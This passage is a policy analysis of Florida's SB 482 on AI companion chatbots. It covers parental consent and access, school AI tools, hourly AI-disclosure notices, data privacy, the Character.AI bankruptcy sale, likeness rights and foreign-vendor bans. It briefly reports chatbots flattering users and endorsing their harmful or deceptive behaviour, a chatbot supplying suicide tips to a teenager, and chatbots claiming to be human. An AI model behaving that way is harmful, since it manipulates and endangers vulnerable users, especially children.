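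More reassuringly, 80% of companion users said they spent more time with their friends than with the chatbot, and 6% said they spent less. But 34% said they had felt uncomfortable with something a companion had said or done.

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, gives a more cautious picture. Pew surveyed 1,458 teenagers and their parents in September and October 2025 and asked about chatbots in general. In the sample, 64% of teenagers used chatbots, 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Only about half of the parents said their teenager used chatbots. That gap supports a consent rule, because some parents would learn of the chatbot only when the platform asked for their consent.

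Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey is the most recent of the three and includes younger children. Two-thirds of those surveyed had used a chatbot. Of the children who used any kind of AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, rising to 48% at ages 16 and 17. Pew's figure was about a third as high, but Pew asked about "emotional support or advice" and counted all teenagers, including those who never used AI, so the two surveys don't show that emotional use tripled. Only 5% of all the children surveyed by Common Sense Media said they would turn first to a chatbot with such problems, but 14% of those who often felt lonely said so.

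ChatGPT was the AI tool children used most in the 2026 survey, at 40%, followed by Google's tools at 24%. No specialised companion app appeared on the survey's list. The February definition probably excluded most general assistants, so many children who confide in AI would have done so through products the consent rule did not cover.

### Whether parents should see every conversation

The right to copies of every conversation drew the most opposition of the five powers. One argument for it is that children often don't tell adults about problems with chatbots. In the 2026 survey, 17% of chatbot users had seen a chatbot say or show something they felt was not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of those told a trusted adult. A parent who can read the conversations doesn't have to rely on the child to speak up. The parent can also see how a relationship with a chatbot has developed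 over weeks, and so could notice problems that a self-harm alert would miss, such as a chatbot flattering a child into dropping her friends.

But teenagers also have an interest in privacy, and a 16-year-old may ask a chatbot about sex, faith or a parent's drinking because no one in the family will know. SB 482 would have given parents access to "past" conversations, which could include things the child had written before any parent was involved. The bill did not require the platform to warn the child. Some teenagers would have stopped asking such questions, and others would have moved to a chatbot the bill did not cover.

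The same power is dangerous for a child in an unsafe home. A girl who tells a chatbot that her stepfather hits her, or a boy who tells it that he is gay, may be at risk if the wrong adult reads the conversation. The bill had no exception for such cases, and even the alert could have gone to the person who caused the harm.

To give parents copies of all past conversations, a platform would have to store them, which would also expose them to hackers. The bill's rules for schools avoided this problem by stating that nobody had to create or keep a transcript for a parent, but its rules for companion chatbots included no such exemption.

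These objections are strongest for older teenagers and weakest for young children, so a single rule for everyone under 18 was a mistake. A better law would give parents full access to the conversations of younger children, perhaps up to age 12, and give parents of teenagers time limits, alerts and a summary of use instead. It would also let a platform alert a crisis service instead of a parent when the child has described abuse at home. Some parents of 15-year-olds will think this is too little, and Sewell Setzer's parents would have seen less under it than under SB 482. But a teenager who expects a parent to read everything is likely to hide the account, and SB 482 gave platforms few ways to find hidden accounts.

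### Whether companies would shut minors out

In its January 2026 letter, CCIA predicted that companies would ban minors altogether rather than risk liability, because they would have to show parents every conversation and could face large penalties and lawsuits. CCIA argued that minors would then lose tools they use for school, creative work and information, which it said raised free speech concerns.

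The prediction is plausible, since companies had begun to set their own limits before Leek filed the bill. Robb and Mann report that in mid-2025 some companion platforms claimed to be for adults only but let users state their own age, while Character.AI marketed its service to children as young as 13. That November, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. It did so after lawsuits and public criticism, though no law required it to show transcripts to parents, so legal risk can lead a company to restrict minors' access.

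OpenAI continued to allow teenagers to use ChatGPT and introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the parent can then set quiet hours, turn off the chatbot's memory and receive an alert if the company detects signs that the teenager may be in serious danger. SB 482 included similar alerts and limits on hours. The biggest difference is that SB 482 would have let parents read the conversations, which OpenAI does not allow. OpenAI's controls also work only if the teenager agrees to link the accounts, whereas SB 482 would have required a parent's consent for the teenager to have an account at all.

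How much minors would lose if companies shut them out depends on which products the law covers. CCIA wrote before the February rewrite, which probably left most homework assistants outside the rule. Excluding minors only from specialised companions is closer to what many child-safety advocates want, and Common Sense Media recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions. The larger problem is that, without an age check, companies may exclude minors only through a line in the terms of service. A 15-year-old who gives a false birth date would still get in, without a parent's consent or any of the safeguards.

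### AI tools in schools

The February text added rules for AI tools that schools give to pupils for teaching, practice or feedback. The rules covered public and private schools and providers of the state's prekindergarten programme. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 47% of AI users aged 9 to 12 used AI on a school computer or tablet.

Before giving a pupil a login to an AI tool, a school would have had to tell the parents what the tool was, why it was being used and how pupils would use it. The notice would also have had to explain how to opt out and how to see the child's account. If a parent opted out, a public school would have had to offer another activity that met a comparable requirement, without penalizing the pupil. Private schools would have had to allow the opt-out but would not have had to provide an alternative.

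The company that provided the tool had to give the school a way to let parents see the account, either through a read-only login or by supplying the information within 30 days of a written request. Thirty days is a long wait for a worried parent, but the risk was lower because these tools, by definition, could not offer companionship.

Senator Erin Grall, a Republican from Vero Beach, proposed an amendment that would have let a pupil use an AI tool only if a parent authorised it, and would have banned such tools before grade 6, when pupils are about 11 (Florida Senate, *Senator Amendment*, 2026). WUWF's *Florida Senate approves 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026) quotes her warning that the technology requires sensitive information about a child and produces "a profile, prediction, monitoring".

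When the full Senate took up the bill on 4 March, Leek offered a substitute for Grall's amendment, and the Senate adopted it. The Florida Senate's *Senate Substitute for Amendment (562678)* (2026) kept the opt-out but replaced her ban with the restriction and exceptions that appeared in the March text. Grall then voted against the bill, which passed 35–2.

The dispute was mainly about children whose parents never reply, who could have used the tool under Leek's rule but not under Grall's. Grall's rule would have protected parents who missed the email, but teachers would have had to run two versions of many lessons, one for pupils with a signed form and one for everyone else. An opt-out rule seems reasonable for a tool that a school has chosen and that is not allowed to imitate a friend. The same bill can consistently require consent for companion chatbots, because no teacher stands between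 the child and the company.

Leek's exception for pupils with disabilities was better than Grall's flat ban, which would have denied a deaf eight-year-old an AI captioning tool if the tool counted as instructional. But Leek's exception for supervised use was so broad that it would have allowed most classroom use of AI. The restriction would mainly have stopped schools from giving young pupils AI tools to use alone, for instance for homework.

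The refiled bill, SB 2-D, kept the school rules and the limit for younger pupils, according to the Florida Senate's staff analysis. By July 2026, after the bill had failed, the state's education department was considering a rule that would require schools to notify parents of approved AI tools and let them opt in or out, according to The Capitolist's *Parental Choice Provided for Artificial Intelligence Tools in Schools* (2026). An agency can adopt such a rule for schools without a vote in the House, but the rule cannot require a companion chatbot company to ask for a parent's consent.

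## Telling users that they are talking to a machine

Under SB 482, parents would have gained their powers over an account only if they consented to it, but the bill also contained two notice duties that did not depend on consent. Both followed an hourly schedule, so they are easy to confuse.

The bot notice was the broader duty and would have applied to users of every age and bots of every kind. At the start of an interaction and at least once an hour after that, the operator would have had to tell the user that he or she was "not engaging in dialogue with a human counterpart".

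The break reminder would have applied only to minors using companion chatbots. At the start of an interaction and at least hourly during it, the platform would have had to remind the child to take a break and say that the chatbot was "artificially generated and not human". A separate provision would have required the platform to tell the child that he or she was interacting with AI, which the first reminder would already have done.

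The bot notice would have reached some minors whom the rules for minors missed, an advantage its sponsors seem not to have mentioned. It did not depend on the user's age, so a 15-year-old who gave a false birth date would still have received it every hour. It also did not depend on the definition of a companion chatbot. The February rewrite probably took most general assistants out of the rules for minors, but they were still bots, so a teenager who confided in one would have received the notice.

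### What changed in February

The Florida Senate's January text allowed bot notices only as pop-ups, defined as visible notifications on the screen of a computer, tablet or smartphone, so the maker of a smart speaker could not have complied. The February text allowed a pop-up "or other prominent notification", and if the device had no screen, it let the operator inform the user in another way, such as a spoken sentence.

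That solved the problem for smart speakers but not for every user who needs to hear the notice. If a blind person talked to a chatbot on a phone, a silent pop-up would have met the requirement because the phone has a screen. A better rule would require the notice to take the same form as the conversation, spoken if the user is speaking and written if the user is typing.

The exemption for employee-only bots, also added in February, was sensible. An accountant who asks the firm's software about tax codes all day doesn't need to be told eight times that it is a machine. The exemption would not have covered a bot that served both staff and customers. It also referred to "a business", so it is unclear whether a county office or a charity would have qualified.

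Neither the March text nor SB 2-D changed these rules in substance, and three questions remained open in all the versions.

The bill did not say whether a single message could meet both duties. A companion chatbot is also a bot, so its operator had to give a child the bot notice and the break reminder at the same moments. "You are talking to an AI, not a person. Please take a break" contains everything that both duties required, and a court would probably have accepted it, but a cautious company might still have shown two messages. Adding a sentence to the statute to say that one message is enough would remove the doubt.

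Another question is what counts as an interaction. If a girl sends a message, eats dinner and replies forty minutes later, the platform has to decide whether she has started a new interaction or continued the old one. This matters less under an hourly rule than under one with a longer interval, because with hourly notices she gets one soon either way.

The bill did not say that a permanent label could replace the hourly message. A company accused of a violation could have shown the Department of Legal Affairs that it used "persistent and conspicuous identity indicators", such as a banner reading "AI" above the conversation, and the department could have considered that evidence. A banner is less irritating than a pop-up and stays on screen, though a user may stop noticing it.

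The bill required platforms to provide the break reminder "by default", which implies that somebody could switch it off, but it did not specify who. If children could, those who most wanted to keep talking would probably have been the first to switch it off.

### California's rule and its replacement

California's SB 243 was the closest model for Florida's break reminder. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law, an operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the user is interacting with AI and, at least every three hours of a continuing conversation, remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Its wording, given in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), is nearly the same as Florida's apart from the interval.

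SB 243 requires much less for adults. The operator must tell them that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human, and does not have to repeat the notice. An earlier draft was closer to the Florida bill. It would have required a notice to every user at the start and every three hours, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*. CCIA and TechNet, another technology trade group, opposed the bill at that stage.

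Unlike SB 482, SB 243 also bars operators from offering a companion chatbot unless they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, and operators must publish its details on their websites. These requirements protect adults as well as children.

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which repeals SB 243's provisions for minors, including the three-hour reminder, and replaces them with a much longer list of duties (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties start on 1 July. If the repeal applies from January, California's children could go six months without a legally required reminder.

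The new law relies more on settings than on messages. For example, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators that admit children must turn off the chatbot's long-term memory by default, and that the law will impose time limits on minors. The late June version of the bill set default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day, which only a parent could change, according to *SB 1119* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). Legislators have since amended the bill, so the final limits may differ.

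### The other states

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI system and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to help. The laws differ on how often companies must repeat the disclosure. The table combines the intervals from MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) with the dates from Tobey and colleagues.

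| Interval for repeated notices | States | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours, for all users | New York | Already |
| Three hours, for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, Rhode Island | 2027 |
| Three hours, for minors only | California, until SB 1119 replaces the rule | Already |
| Three hours, for minors only | Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | 2027 |
| Three hours for adults, one hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington | 2027 |
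| One hour, for all users | Florida's SB 482 | Never |

The twelfth state is Hawaii, whose law is already in effect. MultiState gives no interval for it because the governor had not yet signed the bill in June. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill that month.

Florida's hourly interval for minors was therefore strict but not unique. Its interval for adults was a third as long as the shortest in the table. Florida's bot notice also covered an unusually wide range of products, including customer service and other business uses, which these states' companion chatbot laws generally exempt. Some states had earlier passed separate disclosure laws for AI systems that deal with consumers, and the Florida Senate's staff analysis names Colorado, Maine, Texas and Utah.

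A company that operates nationally could use one timer, set to the strictest rule, because an hourly notice to everyone would satisfy every interval in the table. Users in states with looser rules would then see more notices than their own legislatures thought necessary.

### An evening of three and a half hours

Suppose a 15-year-old talks without a pause from 6 p.m. until 9:30 p.m. to a product that counts as a companion chatbot under both Florida's bill and California's SB 243.

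| User | SB 482 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| A 15-year-old whose age the company knows | At least four notices, at 6, 7, 8 and 9 p.m., each with a reminder to take a break | The initial disclosure and one reminder to take a break, by 9 p.m. |
| A 15-year-old whom the company takes for an adult | At least four notices, with no reminder to take a break | No repeated notice, and an initial one only if a reasonable person would be misled |

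If the Florida company had treated its two duties as separate, the first child would have seen eight messages.

The gap widens when the child takes short breaks. Over five 50-minute conversations, more than four hours in total, Florida's rule would have produced at least five notices, one at the start of each conversation. California's reminder applies to "continuing" interactions, so if each conversation counts as a new one, the child would never reach the three-hour mark. Even teenagers who use a chatbot heavily may have few unbroken sessions that long. A limit on total daily use, such as the two hours in the June version of SB 1119, avoids this problem.

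That version would also have changed the original example. By default, the conversation would have ended at 7 p.m.

### What a reminder might achieve

According to the Florida Senate's staff analysis, disclosure laws are meant to tell consumers, and remind them, that they are dealing with a chatbot and not a human. The analysis cites no evidence that the reminders reduce harm. The surveys by Common Sense Media and Pew do not provide that evidence either, because they did not compare teenagers who received regular reminders with teenagers who did not. The case for an hourly notice to minors therefore has to rest on an argument about how the notice would work, and that argument differs for each effect the notice might have.

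Someone who mistakes a machine for a person on a dating site or help desk may hand over money or secrets he would otherwise have withheld. A notice at the start could correct that mistake. Repeating it helps someone who missed the first notice or joined the conversation late, but otherwise adds little. Judged only by this purpose, California's decision not to repeat the notice to adults looks reasonable.

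Reminders might also weaken an attachment, but the argument for this is much less secure. People who open a companion app usually know that it runs on software, and some become attached anyway. Sewell Setzer's mother complained that the chatbot never told him it was not human, but a boy can know that a character is artificial and still care how it responds to him, so a reminder may not change how he feels.

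The case behind California's new law supports the same conclusion. Legislators named the law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, according to Lecher. The content of the replies mattered in his case, and an hourly notice would probably have told him nothing new, because OpenAI sells ChatGPT openly as an AI product.

Research on flattery by chatbots supports this emphasis on content. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a study by Stanford computer scientists, who found that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often on average than answers from people recruited online. After even one conversation with a flattering chatbot, participants were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict or repair it, and more convinced that they had been right. Users also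 came to trust such chatbots more and to want to use them again. The study did not test whether reminders work, but it does identify a cause of attachment that a reminder does not remove, because the chatbot can resume flattering the user after the pop-up closes.

Finally, a reminder might shorten the session. This is the most plausible benefit for children, since a person absorbed in a conversation loses track of time and any interruption gives her a chance to stop. But the reminder is easy to ignore. SB 482 defined a pop-up as a notification that the user may resolve by interacting with it, which in practice means one tap. A child who talks to a chatbot for two hours every day would see at least 60 notices in a month, and she probably wouldn't read the last as carefully as the first. A parent's time limit is more dependable because it ends the conversation, but a parent has to set it.

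### How a reminder could do harm

Whether a reminder is harmless depends on who receives it and when. Some of the lonely children in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey said they would turn first to a chatbot with a personal problem. Telling such a child every hour that she is talking to a machine may make her feel more alone, or it may persuade her to call a friend. Both reactions are plausible, and a legislature should not assume that the second is more common.

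The danger is greatest in a crisis. A boy might tell a companion chatbot that he wants to die and, two minutes later, get a scheduled message saying that he is not talking to a human and should take a break. He could read it as a rejection. SB 482 had no exception allowing the platform to delay the message, and it did not require the message to name anyone he could talk to instead, though adding a crisis line's number would have cost almost nothing.

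The notice may also give adults false comfort. A parent who knows the law requires hourly warnings may check less often, and a company may point to the warnings when someone asks what it did to protect a child.

These possible harms are inferred from the rule's design and have not been measured, but a trial could measure them. Researchers would randomly assign users to receive a notice every hour, every three hours or not at all, and follow them for several weeks. They would record time spent with the chatbot, attachment to it, loneliness, distress, and whether users turned to other people. SB 482 combined two messages that may work differently, so the trial should test "this is not a human" and "take a break" separately. It should include teenagers, with their parents' consent, because results from adults may not carry over to them. It should also report results separately for participants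 who were lonely or distressed at the start.

State laws may produce some weaker evidence from 2027. Connecticut and Washington will require hourly reminders for minors, while Oregon, Idaho and Nebraska will require them every three hours, so researchers could compare teenagers' use of the same app across those states. The comparison will work only if companies vary the interval by state instead of setting one timer for the whole country. The June version of SB 1119 would have given qualified researchers access to anonymised data from audits of companion chatbots. A state that requires reminders before the evidence exists could make companies share usage data, and could set a date for reviewing the interval.

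### Fixed intervals or signs of risk

A fixed interval is easy to obey and to enforce. An investigator can open the app, wait an hour and see whether the message appears. The company does not have to analyse what the user says, so the rule adds no surveillance. The rule's weakness is that it treats a child practising Spanish the same way as a child planning to hurt himself.

The alternative is a duty that starts when a user shows signs of danger. The laws in the twelve states already impose this duty for suicidal thoughts, and some require more than a single referral. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies to step up their response when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. If a user keeps talking about suicide after receiving a hotline number, Oregon's law requires the company to draw on clinical best practice to decide how the chatbot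 should intervene further. Under California's new law, as Eichen and Leong describe it, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

Such duties share a difficulty with the bill's alerts to parents, because they depend on software that can distinguish real danger from a sad story. The company must also monitor private conversations to detect the signs. SB 482 accepted this monitoring for minors when it required alerts to parents, and the same monitoring could also have triggered referrals.

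Some states have started to regulate what chatbots claim about themselves, which may matter more than how often a notice appears. SB 482 required an hourly notice but did not stop a chatbot from telling a child a minute later that the notice was wrong and that it was a real girl who loved him. Washington's law requires companies to prevent chatbots from claiming to be human to any user. New York went further for minors in a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), the law prohibits flattery and suggestions that the chatbot is a real person with emotions or has an actual relationship with the child. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, warned that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which leaves companies unsure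 where ordinary responsiveness ends. A ban on claiming to be human is much clearer than a ban on flattery, so it is the better choice for a drafter who wants only one of them.

For most bots, a single notice at the start and a truthful answer whenever a user asks if they are talking to a machine would be enough. A shop's help chat would then not have to repeat the notice every hour, and the state would compel less speech, which matters under the First Amendment. For children on companion chatbots, the law should add a daily time limit that only a parent can lift and a crisis referral that appears when the child needs it. If legislators still want an hourly reminder, they should let platforms replace it with the referral while a child is in crisis.

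## Protecting personal data, likenesses and public contracts

Under SB 482, an "artificial intelligence technology company" could not "sell or disclose" users' personal information unless the information was deidentified. The term was broad enough to include almost any business that uses AI, and the rule protected adults as well as children.

Under the Florida Senate's February text, a company that held deidentified data would also have had four duties:

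- take reasonable measures to ensure that nobody could associate the data with a user;
- keep and use the data only in deidentified form, and not try to reidentify it except to test its own methods;
- require anyone who received the data, by contract, to follow the same rules;
- adopt business processes to prevent the accidental release of the data.

All four duties concern data that no longer identifies a person. A company that sold no data and kept every conversation under the user's real name had no duty under this section to deidentify the conversations or protect them from hackers. Critics had pointed to this gap when they asked Leek to address data breaches.

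### How the rule differed from the 2023 privacy law

The definition of deidentified data and the four duties closely follow the Florida Digital Bill of Rights of 2023, as the Florida Senate's staff analysis describes it. The two laws differ much more in whom they cover and what they prohibit.

| | Digital Bill of Rights | SB 482 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those with over $1 billion in annual revenue that also meet a further test | Any that make AI, collect data for it or use it |
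| Sale of personal data | The consumer may opt out | Prohibited unless deidentified |
| Suppliers that handle data for the company | A separate category, called "processors" | No mention |
| Deidentified data | Four duties, and oversight of those who receive the data | The same four duties |

SB 482 would therefore have protected users of a small chatbot company more strongly than the 2023 law protected users of the largest technology companies. The small company could not have sold its users' data, so they would not have needed to opt out.

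### Consent, suppliers and court orders

The bill did not define "personal information". The Florida Bar's task force suggested borrowing the definition in the state's identity theft law, which covers any name or number that can identify a specific person and gives examples such as bank account numbers, fingerprints and medical records. That definition suits fraud, but the most sensitive thing a chatbot company holds is the conversation itself, and a message about an affair, for example, is neither a name nor a number. The Digital Bill of Rights has a better definition, which covers any information that someone could reasonably link to an identifiable person.

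Under the broader definition, conversations would be very hard to deidentify. Removing a woman's name from a year of messages does little to hide her identity if she has mentioned her employer, her street and her sister's illness. Some members of the task force wanted the bill to adopt a deidentification standard from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, which would at least have made clear how much companies had to remove.

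The rule had no exception for a user's consent. If a user asked an AI assistant to book a restaurant table, the assistant would have to give the restaurant the user's name, and that disclosure of personal information would have been unlawful even though the user requested it. A court might have held that a company does not "disclose" information when it follows a user's instructions, but nothing in the text supported that reading.

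The bill's effect on companies' use of suppliers was a bigger problem. Most small AI companies rent servers from a cloud company, and many send each message to a model that another company operates. Both arrangements pass users' information to someone else, so a literal reading of the bill would have outlawed the way most chatbot start-ups work.

The January and February texts also made no exception for court orders. If a judge in a Florida murder trial had ordered a company to produce the defendant's chats, the company could have replied that state law prohibited the disclosure. The judge would almost certainly have enforced the order, but only after an avoidable dispute. A company could have raised the same objection to subpoenas from the Department of Legal Affairs, which was supposed to enforce the bill. The ban even covered the copies of conversations that the bill required platforms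 to give to parents, although a court would have let that specific duty override the general ban.

Leek dealt with part of this in a floor amendment that senators adopted on 4 March. The Florida Senate's *Senate Amendment* (2026) allowed any sale or disclosure "specifically authorized by federal law". A hospital that used AI could then have relied on the federal health-privacy rules, which permit sharing records for treatment. Banks and insurers may have needed the amendment too, because the bill overrode the exemptions that often keep them outside Florida's consumer protection law. But the amendment did not cover the man booking a table, the start-up renting a server or the judge in the murder trial. The rule still needed exceptions for disclosures that a user requests, for suppliers under contract to protect the data, and for legal process.

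### The sale of Character.AI

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, whose chatbot helped to inspire the bill. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and sought a buyer for substantially all its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The assets for sale included users' conversations.

The opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed one day before Character Technologies selected it and offered $10 million for the app and its users' data. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reported that the judge approved the company as opening bidder on condition that Character Technologies reveal who was behind the bid, and that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

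The contract the two companies signed on 16 November required a court order that would let the chats move without further consent and protect the buyer from liability for earlier conversations. Character Technologies' promises about privacy and age checks expired when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for the period after that, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

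The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of Character.AI users' data. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that Florida's was among them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), which draws on a press release from California's attorney general, the attorneys general counted more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to registered minors. They also argued that every chat was linked to a user's profile, and that the company's privacy policy had told users "we do not sell personal information".

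Smirks and Pangs won the platform at an auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million, and a Disney company agreed to pay $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the technology. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character Technologies denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said users' information would move with the platform so that they could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not be transferred. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

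The exclusion of minors is an improvement, and the states' objections probably helped bring it about. But it can cover only users the company knows are minors, so the chats of a 15-year-old who gave a false birth date will go to the buyer with the adults' chats. The company also did not explain what will happen to chats that a 19-year-old user had at 15, or whether it will delete the minors' data that the buyer is not taking.

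### The same sale under SB 482

If the March text had become law and taken effect on 1 July 2026, its rule on closing accounts might have mattered more to Florida's children than its data rule. If Character.AI counted as a companion platform and sorted minors' accounts to target content or advertising, it would have had 90 days to close any of those accounts that lacked a parent's consent. For accounts it had already identified on 1 July, that period would have ended on 29 September, about two weeks before the bankruptcy. The company would then have had to delete the data. Data deleted before the bankruptcy could not have become an asset in it, but the bill set no deadline for deletion.

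The data rule would have applied directly to adults' chats, because chats linked to profiles are not deidentified and the bill had no exception for the sale of a whole business. On its ordinary meaning, the rule would have prohibited Character Technologies from transferring Floridians' chats to Smirks and Pangs, but not those of users in other states. The attorney general could have relied on a clear statutory ban instead of arguing over what a privacy policy had promised.

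However, a Floridian who had spent two years building characters could not have kept them by agreeing to the transfer. The ban would also probably not have applied if an investor had bought the company's shares instead of its assets, because the same company would still have held the chats, even though the two deals look identical to the user. A more useful rule would let data move with a working service if the buyer takes on the seller's privacy promises and users have time to delete their chats first.

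Federal bankruptcy law makes the answer less certain. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code limits sales of personal information when a company's privacy policy prohibits transferring it to outsiders. The court may approve a sale that breaks the policy only after a privacy ombudsman is appointed and a hearing is held, and only if nobody shows that the sale would violate other law. Florida could have used SB 482 to show such a violation. But many policies allow a transfer when the business changes hands. In those cases the limits do not apply, and the state would have needed another argument. The buyer might also have argued that a state cannot block a sale that a federal court has approved for the benefit of creditors.

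Leek's amendment would have made the dispute harder to resolve. The buyer could have argued that section 363 "specifically authorized" the sale, so SB 482 did not prohibit it. Each law would then have depended on the other, because the federal court could approve the sale only if it broke no state law, and the state law allowed the sale if federal law authorized it. Florida would have been in a stronger position under the February text, which lacked the exception. A legislature that wants its privacy rule to apply in bankruptcy should state that a court's general power to approve a sale does not count as specific authorization.

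### Likenesses made with AI

Section 540.08 of the Florida Statutes already prohibits anyone from publicly using a person's name, portrait, photograph or other likeness for trade, commercial or advertising purposes without that person's express written or oral consent. The person can sue to stop the use and recover damages, including the fee they could reasonably have charged. The protection lasts for 40 years after the person's death, during which a spouse or child can usually give or refuse consent.

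SB 482 would have added a separate rule, with the same consent requirement and remedies, for a likeness "created through generative artificial intelligence". Martinez, in *Mind the Gap*, a comment on the website of the University of Miami's law review, calls this perhaps the bill's most novel and legally significant element and argues that it would help close a gap in the law. The gap was probably small. If a soap company prints an AI-made picture of a singer on its boxes, it already uses her "other likeness", whichever tool made the picture. The new rule would have clarified her existing right by removing a possible defence, that nobody ever photographed or drew her.

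More importantly, neither the existing law nor the bill mentions a person's voice, although AI can now copy one from a short recording. Tennessee added voices to its likeness law in 2024 with the ELVIS Act. Under SB 482, an advertiser who used a cloned voice without the person's name or picture could have argued that a voice is not a "likeness".

The January text defined "person" to include government bodies, so a resident might have been able to sue a city whose tourism campaign used an AI-made image of her. The February text dropped those words.

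Both texts kept the existing exception for genuine news reports of public interest, as long as the likeness is not used for advertising. The February text added an exception for AI-made likenesses in the news, but only if the report contained "a clear acknowledgement of speculation" about whether the material was authentic. That condition suits a report on a video that might be fake, but not a station that shows a fake video of a mayor and tells viewers it is fake, because the station isn't speculating. The station could still have relied on the general exception, unless a court decided that the specific one replaced it for all AI-made material. Requiring a label saying that the material was AI-made would have avoided the problem.

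### Whether toolmakers would be liable for their users

CCIA objected that the likeness rule could make technology companies liable for what other people do with general-purpose tools. It wanted the bill to hold companies liable only if they had actual knowledge of the misuse, and to include a notice-and-takedown system, in which a company avoids liability by removing material after a complaint. It argued that companies would otherwise remove lawful content or limit creative tools to protect themselves.

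The text gives little support to this objection where a company only supplies the tool. The rule applied to a person who would "publish, print, display, or otherwise publicly use" the likeness for a commercial purpose. If a car dealer asks an image generator for a picture of a famous actor and puts it on a billboard, the dealer has publicly used the likeness, while the company behind the generator has only delivered a picture to one customer. Florida's Supreme Court also read the existing law narrowly in 2005, when it held in a case about the film *The Perfect Storm* that section 540.08 does not apply to works that do not directly promote a product or service. A legislature can write a law that reaches toolmakers, as Tennessee's did by expressly covering software whose primary purpose is to produce unauthorised likenesses.

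The objection is stronger for companies that show AI-made material to the public. A social network earns money by displaying its customers' advertisements. Florida law limits the liability of media companies that unknowingly run an advertisement without the necessary consent, but this protection covers radio, television, newspapers, magazines and "similar" periodicals. SB 482 re-enacted it without adding websites. Federal law protects websites from many claims over their users' posts, but courts disagree about whether this includes claims over a person's likeness. A companion platform faces a similar risk if a user creates a chatbot with a living actor's name and face and the platform offers it to everyone else.

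This risk predates SB 482. Section 540.08 already applies to anyone who displays a likeness commercially and has no knowledge requirement, so CCIA was asking Florida to correct an older law. The request was reasonable, and the legislature could have met most of it by extending the media's protection to online platforms that promptly remove an advertisement after a complaint. Neither the February nor the March text included this change.

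### The ban on contracts with foreign AI companies

The bill's rule on public contracts had little to do with chatbots. Since 2023, Florida has prohibited state and local government bodies from signing contracts that would give companies tied to seven "foreign countries of concern" access to people's personal identifying information. The countries are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela under the Maduro regime, and Syria. The law covers companies that one of those governments owns or controls, and companies based in those countries or organised under their laws.

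SB 482 would have removed that condition for AI. From 1 July 2026, it would have barred government bodies from knowingly buying AI technology from such a company, even as a small part of a larger product. Before bidding, every AI supplier would have had to provide a sworn statement, under penalty of perjury, that it had none of these ties. The 2023 law already requires a similar statement for contracts that involve personal data.

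Dropping the personal-data condition would have mattered for sensitive systems that hold no such data. Under the 2023 law, a city may buy software from a Chinese company to control the pumps at its water plant. The case for the change is strong, because a hostile government could do more damage through that software than through a list of library members.

However, the ban was weaker than it looked because it depended on who signed the contract, not on where the technology came from. A Florida company could have built its product on a Chinese model that anyone can download and truthfully sworn that it had no ties to China. A Miami dealer could have sold the city a Chinese security camera with AI features, even though the city could not have bought it directly from the manufacturer. If the concern is sabotage or spying, the sworn statement should also name the model and its developer's country.

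The renewal clause in the January and February texts was also too broad, because it prohibited government bodies from renewing any "contract" with a company tied to one of the seven countries, not just contracts for AI. Under a literal reading, a county could have signed a new contract for Chinese-made buses but could not have renewed its old one. The Florida Senate's staff analysis describes the clause as covering only AI contracts, which was surely the intention. Adding "for artificial intelligence technology" after "a contract" would have made the text match.

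## Enforcing the rules

The Department of Legal Affairs would have enforced the rules on children's accounts, bots and personal data through the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), the state's general consumer law. This system would not have covered the bill's rules on likenesses, public contracts and school tools.

Under the bill, a mother who found that a companion app had let her 13-year-old son keep an account without her consent could have complained to the department.

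### From a complaint to a lawsuit

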